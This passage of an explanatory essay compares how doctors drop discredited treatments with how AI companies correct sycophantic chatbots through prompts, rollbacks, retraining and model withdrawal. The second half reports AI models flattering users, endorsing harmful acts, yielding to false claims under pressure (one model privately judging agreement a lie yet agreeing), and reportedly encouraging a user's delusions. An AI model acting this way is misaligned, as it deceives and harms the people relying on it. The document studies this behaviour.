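People other than doctors reacted too. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on treatments that doctors had reason to abandon. In one of the hormone studies it covers, it was unclear whether patients or doctors had started the decline. Another found that manufacturers had sharply cut their spending on promotion. Patients' demand, doctors' beliefs and marketing therefore all changed in the same direction at about the same time.

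An earlier warning had much less effect. In 1998, a trial called HERS found that combined therapy did not protect women with heart disease. In Marin County, California, use of combined therapy fell by 14% between 1998 and 2001, but by 57% in the years after the 2002 results, according to *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*. Doctors could reasonably have thought that HERS did not apply to most of their patients, who had no heart disease.

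The correction may also have gone too far. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* points out that most women in the 2002 trial were more than ten years past menopause, so its results may not apply to younger women. Doctors reacted to the trial's evidence of harm within months, but prescribing did not recover after later evidence suggested that women closer to menopause could take hormones without additional risk. Yang and Toriola (2024), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women*, found that only 4.7% of postmenopausal American women were using hormones by 2020.

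### Rofecoxib and the drugs that replaced it

On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew rofecoxib because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. Karha and Topol call this the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*. Doctors had taken up rofecoxib unusually fast, and they stopped prescribing it even faster, but only because it was no longer for sale. Their prescribing of similar drugs is a better test of whether their habits changed.

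Rofecoxib was a COX-2 inhibitor, a class of painkillers designed to be gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. California Healthline's *Number of COX-2 Inhibitor Prescriptions Decreased by 43% in 2004* reports that US prescriptions for the class fell from 4.5 million in September 2004 to 2.7 million in December. At least half of that 40% drop must have come in less than three months. At first, many doctors switched to other drugs in the class. New prescriptions for Celebrex and Bextra rose by 25% in the week after rofecoxib's withdrawal, and the increase shrank only as reports raised doubts about all COX-2 inhibitors.

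Bextra left the market in April 2005 at the request of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. Celebrex remained on sale, but CNN Money (2005) reported in June that its prescriptions were 40% lower than before rofecoxib's withdrawal. This drop is better evidence that prescribing habits had changed, because doctors could still have chosen Celebrex.

The response was uneven elsewhere. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* (Parkinson, Doljagore et al., 2011) reports that about 80% of people taking COX-2 inhibitors in the United Kingdom stopped within six months. The study itself followed 564 Australian women in their late seventies and early eighties who had taken rofecoxib. Regular users were more likely than occasional users to start another COX-2 inhibitor. Within 100 days of the withdrawal, 44% of regular users had started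 meloxicam, which the researchers also count as a COX-2 inhibitor, and 28% had started celecoxib (Celebrex), compared with 15% and 9% of occasional users.

Australian doctors also readily took up a new drug of the same kind. *Actions following adverse drug events* reports that lumiracoxib, which the government began to subsidize in 2006, spread faster than meloxicam had in 2002. Within about a year it was nearly as widely used as celecoxib and meloxicam. The regulator then cancelled lumiracoxib's registration because the drug could cause serious liver damage. Many doctors evidently still wanted to prescribe this kind of drug, even though two had been withdrawn.

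### Practices that outlast the evidence

Niven and colleagues' review covers 39 studies that measured how use of a discredited practice changed. Use fell in all 13 studies where someone had actively tried to reduce it, and in 23 of the 26 where nobody had. At first sight, this suggests that doctors usually respond to contrary evidence.

These totals are too encouraging. Nine of the 13 active efforts consisted of taking a drug off the market, which almost guarantees that its use will fall. Fourteen of the 39 studies are about either rofecoxib's withdrawal or hormone therapy, so the totals count those two events many times. Researchers may also be more likely to study a practice that has visibly changed. A later review, *Using theories and frameworks to understand how to reduce low-value healthcare*, found a lower success rate. Of 14 studies of efforts to reduce an unhelpful practice, ten reported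 success, two reported mixed results and two reported failure.

Evidence against a practice can also reduce it only partly, or not measurably at all. After a trial found that opening narrowed heart arteries with a balloon or stent worked no better than drugs for many patients with stable chest pain, doctors performed the procedure less often, but a considerable number of these patients still received it. Another trial found no benefit from opening a blocked artery some days after a heart attack, but neither the trial nor revised guidelines measurably changed how often doctors did it. After trials found no benefit from vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured vertebra, fewer patients were referred for it, but a larger share of those referred had the procedure.

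Some practices persist because nobody has tested them properly. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reports that for 25 years doctors widely gave lidocaine after heart attacks to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, without evidence that it worked. Much of that delay was therefore time taken to detect the problem rather than to correct it.

### What the 17-year figure measures

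The common claim that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice is a poor guide to how quickly a profession corrects a habit. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three estimates of 17 years measured different things.

One estimate covered the time from original research to use in practice. It was the sum of average delays from separate studies, each covering one phase, such as publication or the writing of guidelines. One of those phases could take from 6 to 13 years, which puts the total between 17 and 23 years. Another estimate came from tracing five advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of scientific papers. Three took 17 years, and the others took 13 and 21. The last estimate covered the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, which was typically 12 years, with an upper limit of 17.

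Only one of the 23 papers ended its measurement when doctors used the result. Several others worked backward from successful treatments, which leaves out research that never reached patients. Most importantly, these studies are about getting something new into use. A new drug must be developed, tested and approved before any doctor can prescribe it, whereas a doctor can stop prescribing an old one immediately.

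### Trials of feedback and letters

Randomized trials give the best evidence of how fast doctors can change an approval-seeking habit, because several have directly tested ways to reduce unneeded antibiotic prescribing. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three methods over 18 months with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The methods were a computer prompt that suggested other treatments, a requirement to write a justification for each antibiotic prescription in the patient's record, and a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers. Each practice received none, some or all of these, and all the clinicians were taught the guidelines.

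Inappropriate prescribing fell 7.0 percentage points more with written justification than in the control group, and 5.2 points more with peer comparison. The suggested alternatives had no clear effect. The control group's rate fell by 11 points, which AAFP, the professional body for American family doctors, attributes to clinicians knowing they were being watched.

The researchers then stopped all three methods and checked prescribing again after a year. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates.

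| Group | Inappropriate prescribing when the methods stopped | 12 months later | Gap from controls, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 14.2% | 11.8% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points, then 3.0 |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points, then 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points, then 5.5 |

Written justification had lost four-fifths of its advantage over the controls, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Peer comparison kept more than half of its advantage. If each gap shrank at a steady rate, it would halve about every 5 months for written justification and every 15 or 16 months for peer comparison. These figures are rough because some practices had received more than one method and part of the narrowing came from improvement among the controls. That improvement also suggests that being watched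 was not the only reason for the controls' earlier progress.

Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) suggests that the effect of peer comparison lasted longer because careful prescribing had become part of clinicians' professional self-image. Written justification depended on a prompt that had disappeared. Peer comparison can also be seen as using a doctor's wish for colleagues' approval to counter the wish for the patient's approval.

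Other studies of peer comparison have had mixed results. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* found that a reduction in prescribing was moderately sustained after another program's monthly feedback ended. But *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of several kinds of prescribing and test ordering, found that comparing doctors with their peers worked in only four of seven trials.

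A single letter can change how doctors prescribe almost immediately, though the effect is small. Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, identified 1,581 English practices whose antibiotic prescribing rates were in the top fifth for their area. On September 29, 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every doctor in half of these practices, telling them that their practice prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80% of practices in its area. The letter suggested three alternatives, such as giving a prescription to use only if the patient did not improve.

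In October, these practices already prescribed 3.1% fewer antibiotics than the controls. The reduction averaged 3.3% over six months, with no sign of growing or fading. At the end of March the control practices got the letter too, and in April the gap shrank to 1.1%, too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the letter working within weeks, although the gap could also have narrowed partly because the first letter's effect was wearing off. The mailing cost £4,335, or about six pence for each prescription avoided.

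In the same trial, posters and leaflets meant to discourage patients from expecting antibiotics made no clear difference to prescribing over four months. In the first month, practices that displayed them prescribed slightly more.

In 2018, Jason Doctor and colleagues reported a randomized trial of 861 clinicians in San Diego County who had written prescriptions for 170 people who later died of an overdose. The county's medical examiner sent some of the clinicians a letter about their patient's death, urging them to prescribe safely. Over the next three months, the amount of opioids in prescriptions filled by the patients of clinicians who were sent the letter fell by 9.7% relative to the control group.

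General teaching seems to do less. *Evaluating an implementation strategy in cardiovascular prevention to improve prescribing of statins* (Keller, Hirsch and colleagues, 2013) studied 151 German family doctors. About half were invited to two sessions, each two and a half hours long, on judging a patient's risk of heart disease. Among patients at very high risk, the share receiving a cholesterol-lowering statin rose from 20.4% to 23.3% in the invited group and from 19.9% to 23.9% in the other. The aim was to get doctors to prescribe more of a useful drug, which may be easier or harder than getting them to prescribe less of a popular one.

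### Why some corrections are fast

Central control makes the biggest difference, but only if the authority can stop the practice. Niven and colleagues describe a study in which use of two weight-loss drugs, fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, did not change after reports of harm and fell only when the drugs left the market. Even the FDA's strongest warning had no effect on the use of cisapride, a drug for stomach disorders. Reminders of "do not do" recommendations from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, also made no measurable difference to two practices.

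Hormone therapy shows that a profession can also change quickly without a ban. Its harm was serious, and the news reached patients as well as doctors. Publicity may have mattered as much as the evidence. In 2000, researchers stopped part of a large trial early because the blood pressure drug doxazosin was riskier than an older type of drug and no more effective. Yet EmpowHER, a women's health website, reports that doxazosin use declined only modestly. This one comparison can't show whether the difference came from publicity, the size of the harm or what patients wanted.

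Doctors can stop prescribing a drug more easily when they can offer the patient a substitute instead of a refusal. When they gave up short-acting calcium channel blockers for high blood pressure, prescriptions for other blood pressure drugs rose in proportion. But a substitute may have a similar fault, as the Australian women's switch to meloxicam shows. Offering one may also not be enough when patients want the original drug, since Meeker and colleagues' prompts suggesting alternatives to antibiotics had no clear effect.

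Payment can sustain a practice or help end it. In one study in Niven and colleagues' review, the way hospitals were funded was associated with whether they stopped using an ineffective breathing treatment for chronic lung disease. The Spanish health service's authorization rule for etoricoxib, described earlier, also kept prescribing down only while it was in force.

Patients' approval is probably the main obstacle to reducing antibiotic prescribing. After July 2002, many women no longer wanted hormones, so doctors who stopped prescribing them risked disappointing few patients. Doctors who stop giving antibiotics for colds, however, will meet new patients every winter who hope for them. The letter from England's Chief Medical Officer also goes out every year, according to Gold, Ratajczak and colleagues (2021) in *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*. In an evaluation of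 a repeat of the letter, prescribing was 3.69% lower over six months, according to SHEA's *Chief Medical Officers Can Reduce Antibiotic Prescribing*.

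## What a rollback removes and what it leaves

A company can correct a chatbot for all its users at once, while a health service has to persuade each doctor. But the company's quickest methods, a new system prompt and a rollback, don't change the data and training that produced the habit.

### Five ways to correct a released model

The table lists the main methods, with times from cases described earlier. Meta's case involved formulaic replies and too many emojis rather than flattery.

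| Method | Time in a documented case | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours (ChatGPT, April 2025) | The instructions before each conversation | The habit in the weights |
| Rollback | About 24 hours once begun (ChatGPT, April 2025) | The weights, which return to an earlier version | Any habit the earlier version had |
| Repaired reward | 41 days (Meta's characters, versions 12 to 13) | What training favors from then on | Habits from earlier stages of training |
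| Retrained or new model | 22 days (GPT-6 Luna, 2026); about 15 weeks (GPT-4o to GPT-5, 2025) | The weights | The same habit in other models and shared data |
| Withdrawal | As soon as the company removes the model | Which models people can choose | Copies elsewhere |

The times for Meta and GPT-6 Luna run from one release to the next, so they include the time each company took to notice the fault. GPT-5 was an entirely new model, so reducing sycophancy alone might have taken much less than 15 weeks.

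Withdrawal is the most thorough method on the list, but a company can easily reverse it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model lacked the rapport they had built with the old one. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Sam Altman then announced that GPT-4o would return immediately for paying users.

### Changing the instructions

A short instruction can remove most of the sycophancy that a test detects. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight versions of Google's Gemini 350 prompts designed to invite agreement or praise. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored the answers from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5. The average score fell from 2.21 to 1.16 when Keough added a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement and challenge false premises. For prompts that demanded praise for the user's intellect or abilities, it fell from 3.27 to 1.28.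 A longer instruction, which made the models work through a series of checks before answering, did worse than the short one in seven of the eight versions.

Such an instruction can also make a model cold. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who pressed for agreement, praise or support over five messages. In 390 conversations, they counted how often the tested model gave in, flattered the user or slanted its advice. In another 110, they counted how often it ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances, or overrode the user's choices.

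With an instruction to prioritize accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failure rate on the second measure rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its failure rate on the second measure rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The researchers also checked whether models changed their view when the user produced good evidence, and all eight models still passed with either prompt.

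The researchers used a third prompt to ask for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It reduced sycophancy to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash without making either model colder than it was originally. They had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well on other tests.

A correction to ChatGPT's system prompt also does not help people who use products that other developers build on the same model, because those developers usually write their own system prompts.

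### What OpenAI restored in April 2025

A rollback restores an older set of weights with all its habits. In the worked example of repeated training, going back one round from the twelfth would lower the share of flattering answers only from 95.5% to 92.8%. To return to 5%, the company would have to go back to the original model and give up all the improvements made in those twelve rounds.

The April 2025 update was probably a larger change than one round in that example, because users noticed the difference within days. But OpenAI replaced it with the March version, which had already drawn complaints.

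It is unknown how much sycophancy the rollback removed. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", but its accounts don't include a sycophancy score for either version.

GPT-5 was about 70% less sycophantic than GPT-4o. OpenAI probably made this comparison with the version of GPT-4o that people were using in the summer of 2025. If so, a good deal of sycophancy remained after the rollback.

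### How a habit outlives a checkpoint

Even completely correcting one model does not change its training data or any other models trained on its answers. The clearest evidence that a habit can spread this way involves preference data, which developers often reuse.

When Blank and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on the preference data made for OLMo 3, its sycophancy more than doubled, as it had with the Qwen answers described earlier. The researchers also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of older models. The new models were usually more sycophantic when the preferred answers came from a much more sycophantic model than the rejected answers did. The logarithm of the ratio between the two older models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the new models' sycophancy.

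The evidence on reused reward models is indirect. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models sometimes favor agreement with a user's mistake, so a developer who trained a new model with one could pass on that preference. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether the habit comes back when a corrected chat model is trained again with its old reward model.

A new model can also learn directly from an older model's answers. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning uses ideal answers written by people or by existing models. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers alone, its sycophancy rose less than half as much as with preference learning.

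Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar effect for traits other than sycophancy, including a tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. Gemini 3 Flash showed this tendency when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the ones originally used to train OLMo 3. But the amount of negative emotion the model expressed when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

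One model can pass some traits to another through data that has no visible connection to those traits. In an experiment published by Anthropic, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when the two models shared a base model, as successive updates of a single chatbot often do. The experiment did not involve flattery, so it shows only that traits can spread this way.

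Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep using them even after the developer releases a corrected version. Companies may also keep old models available to developers after replacing them in their own chatbots. For a 2026 paper, Pulipaka and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, and GPT-4o, which had stopped being ChatGPT's default model the year before. They used them to write challenges and grade answers, not to advise anyone. Nobody seems to have measured how many people still take advice from versions that a company has since corrected.

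Saved notes about a user can also remain after a rollback. If a company restores old weights but keeps the notes, the restored model will still receive whatever the replaced model recorded about the user's opinions and preferences.

### Deleting the bad examples

A developer who traces a habit to the training data might try to delete the examples responsible and retrain the model. This works when the bad examples are distinct from the rest. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 19% of the time. Another language model then picked out 6,000 examples to remove, including 97% of the risky advice, and the harmful answers disappeared after retraining.

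Rosser and Lee had much less success with habits that a model picked up from an ordinary mix of data, such as telling people that their feelings were valid. They trained a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples, fewer than 0.2% of which contained such wording. They then ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the habit, removed the top 10% and trained the model again. It validated feelings as much as before. Of the seven habits they studied, only refusing harmful requests was clearly easier to remove this way than by deleting examples at random. To save computing, they trained on about 1% of the full dataset and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so full training might give different results.

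One possible explanation is that the model already associates such habits with being an assistant, so fine-tuning on almost any assistant's answers would bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced several of the same habits, which fits this explanation, although the model validated feelings less than after training on the full mix.

Replacing answers may work better than deleting them. In Google DeepMind's experiment, deleting the 734 of 10,000 examples that mentioned a date barely reduced the doubt about the year in the model's answers, but replacing Gemini's answers with those from the OLMo 3 data removed it. The same approach might work for sycophancy if the developer can find a less sycophantic model that writes equally good answers.

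Reading the data can also mislead developers. In some of OLMo 3's preference pairs, only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise in the user's message. Blank and colleagues found that the endorsing answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. A developer who checked this would have concluded that the data taught the model to correct people, but it made the model give in more often. Blank and colleagues also found that developers could remove more than 70% of the preference data without reducing sycophancy. As a remedy, the researchers suggest taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

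A company also has to decide which stage of training to repair. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared finished Gemini models with versions that had received only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The two behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, which suggests that the later training added little. If sycophancy in Gemini follows the same pattern, removing a faulty reward from the later training would leave most of the sycophancy in place, although a reward that penalizes it might still reduce it. The team cautions that the finding may not hold for other companies' models.

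### Successive models on the same test

Newer models do better than older ones in several comparisons. Anthropic had an automated auditor look for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology in about 4,000 investigations of each of its models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports the results from Anthropic's system card: on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. The difference is small, and the paper gives no margin of error.

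The change at OpenAI looks larger. In the conversations run by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of five models that were sycophantic about half the time or more, while GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic 27.4% of the time. Part of the gap may come from comparing different lines of model, Sol and Astra, since OpenAI also makes a GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol also did much better than GPT-5.5 in the memory tests described earlier.

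Sycophancy does not always fall steadily from one model generation to the next. In Keough's tests without special instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 for the Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 3.0 then reversed the increase. Averaged over all the instructions Keough tried, the best 3.0 model scored 1.42, practically the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. That 3.0 model was also the judge, although Keough found no sign that it favored its own generation. The human checks on its scores are weak evidence, because the five raters included Keough and three family members.

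Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no general improvement. They sent 54 models from eight companies the same 60 opening messages, each from a person leaning one way on a decision. Every model raised more considerations for the person's leaning than against it. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

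These findings can both be true because the tests measure different behavior. Conlon and Schwardmann looked only at a model's first reply, while 94% of the sycophantic failures that Pulipaka and colleagues identified came later in the conversation. Newer models may still start by supporting the user's leaning but hold their position better when the user pushes back. The 54 models also predate GPT-6.

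Even recent models often give in if a user persists. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model argued for a false belief or a stereotype for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. The table shows how often four models had endorsed that view by the fifth and twenty-fifth turns.

| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
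|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief figures include 2% to 8% of cases in which the model never gave the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have affected its own result. Few real users would argue about one fact for 25 turns, so we can't infer much from these rates about how often people encounter the habit. But the results show that a model can pass a five-turn test and still give in later.

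In one of these conversations, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, the model had identified agreement as a lie and planned to correct the user, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analyzed turns where the model gave in. Improving only a model's knowledge would therefore leave many of these failures in place.

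The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of model. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval, the test in which a user argues against a model's answer, on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-4o graded the answers and found 93 cases of sycophancy. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 40 in the same answers, and the two agreed on 29. The researchers checked 20 of Gemini's cases by hand and found no real sycophancy. In nine, the model had rightly corrected a mistake, which SycEval counts as sycophancy by design. In the other 11, it had kept its correct answer but worded it differently.

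Models also still praise people more readily than they accept false claims. In Keough's study, prompts that demanded praise got the most sycophantic answers. A journalist found a similar pattern in five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. ChatGPT rejected the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, but after a short conversation it called the journalist's intelligence "clearly above average". Five prompts are weak evidence, but they show how a chatbot can do well on factual tests and still flatter.

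### Training a model not to flatter

Targeted training can greatly reduce sycophancy on the kind of question it covers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* tested supervised pinpoint tuning, which finds the attention heads (small parts of the network) most involved in sycophancy and trains only those. In SmolLM, a small open model, the sycophancy rate fell from 24% to 3%, and accuracy improved. But with a differently worded prompt, the rate fell only from 26.6% to 19.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

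There is less evidence about side effects in commercial chatbots. The less flattering version of GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors than the one it replaced, but OpenAI had also made its answers shorter, so the cause is unclear.

Training that treats every change of mind as a fault could also make a model needlessly stubborn. Pulipaka and colleagues applied the scoring method of SYCON Bench, a test that counts how often a model changes sides, to 55 conversations in which the user produced valid new evidence. It recorded a change of side in 25 of them, but by the researchers' own standard the model had done nothing wrong in 14 of those. Training a model to lower its SYCON score could therefore teach it to ignore good evidence.

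Later training may also undo a correction. No experiment described here followed a corrected model through further training, but the final stage of OLMo 3's training gives some indirect evidence. Blank and colleagues found that this stage barely changed the model's tendency to give in to challenges, while Yang and colleagues found that it raised agreement in their opinion test. A model that passes a sycophancy test after preference learning may therefore fail it by the time of release, so a developer would need to repeat the test after every later stage of training.

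## When users want the habit kept

In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to replace a sycophantic version of ChatGPT with an earlier one. But when the company removed GPT-4o that August, users protested so strongly that it brought the model back within days and kept it for another six months. People often like a model that affirms them, and companies profit when users return, so even a quick technical fix can be delayed, weakened or reversed.

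### People prefer the model that takes their side

The clearest evidence of this preference comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first tested how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Some messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. They endorsed harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time.

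Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because it matches the average of the figures for the three sets of messages (48 for ordinary requests for advice, 51 and 47 for the other two). A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either defended or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

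After one conversation about a real conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

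Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and rated themselves about 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

People stated these intentions after a single session and may behave differently over months. The only alternative to taking the user's side that the experiments tested was disapproval. A tactful answer that explained the other person's view without condemning the user might have lost less approval. But OpenAI found a similar pattern in its A/B test before the April 2025 update, in which users were more likely to return to the version that turned out to be more flattering.

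Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct sycophancy, because developers have little reason to remove a habit that brings users back. They suggest that regulators could require developers to test models for it before release.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The table gives the main dates.

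| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose GPT-4o |
| Within days | GPT-4o returns as an option for paying subscribers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI says ChatGPT may switch to another model in sensitive conversations |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, except in some business and education accounts |
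| April 3, 2026 | Those accounts lose it too |

The September change was a partial correction. Subscribers could still select GPT-4o, but a different model might answer when a conversation became emotional. Some people at OpenAI wanted to go further. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. OpenAI kept the model available for three more months.

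When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not mention sycophancy in the announcement, but it did say that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. It therefore also had a business reason to drop GPT-4o once few people used it.

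The 0.1% figure understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o, because only paying subscribers could select a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out. If 5% of users had that choice, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. Even 0.1% can be a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 out of 100 million daily users.

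After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use it in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On February 17, OpenAI withdrew the developer version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, but it kept one from November 2024. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users had already begun building their own substitutes.

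### The users' case for keeping it

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o on X. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. In about 27% of them, users expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression.

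Many also objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" were more than three times as likely as others to demand rights or fair treatment, but only 31 posts used such words.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 through March 2026. An AI model labeled each post with up to two reasons the user gave for keeping GPT-4o.

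| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style or quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

These people wanted more than praise. Some thought GPT-5 was worse at creative work, and others had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o. A company that removes a tool without warning harms people who have built their work around it, even if the replacement is better on average.

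However, the posts don't show what most users thought. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and all the posts used the campaign's hashtag.

OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the final retirement, but users protested again. Posting peaked around February 13 at a higher level than in August, yet OpenAI went ahead. The amount of protest therefore doesn't explain why the company gave way only in August. By February, most users had already adopted its newer models.

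### Warmth and flattery

Wanting a warm chatbot is different from wanting a flattering one. A model can be friendly while telling someone that their plan won't work, and it can endorse a bad plan coldly. When former GPT-4o users called its successors "cold," "robotic" and "soulless," as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports, they were complaining about a lack of warmth.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues independently varied whether a reply took the participant's side and whether its tone was warm and human or neutral and machinelike. Taking the participant's side increased trust and the intention to return. A warm tone had no clear effect of its own on either, though it appeared to reduce the sycophantic reply's advantage in moral trust, which is belief in the model's integrity.

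This suggests that affirmation matters more than tone in winning people over, at least at first. But participants read only one reply, while GPT-4o users had months to grow attached to it. Tone may matter more in a long relationship.

People may also struggle to tell which of the two they like. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Someone who misses GPT-4o's understanding may partly miss being told that they were right, without recognizing this as flattery. Wu's categories don't separate the two, because praise from a sycophantic model could count as emotional support or as a good conversational style.

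If most users want warmth rather than agreement, a company can correct sycophancy without losing them. The prompt described earlier, in which Pulipaka and colleagues asked for both accuracy and warmth, suggests that this is possible. OpenAI's new settings for warmth and enthusiasm could serve the same purpose, but only if a warmer setting doesn't make the model more likely to agree with users.

### Users who wanted candor

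Other users have objected to sycophancy, most visibly in April 2025, when their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw an update. The Community Alignment data also showed that raters do not always favor validation.

Soha's *Người đàn ông kiện OpenAI vì ảo giác từ ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit in which John Jacquez, who has schizoaffective disorder, says that GPT-4o encouraged his delusions by calling him a prophet and declaring its love for him. He began to doubt what it had told him when GPT-5 arrived with a colder, more objective manner, and by this account the change that the protesters mourned helped him recover. He wants OpenAI to take GPT-4o off the market entirely.

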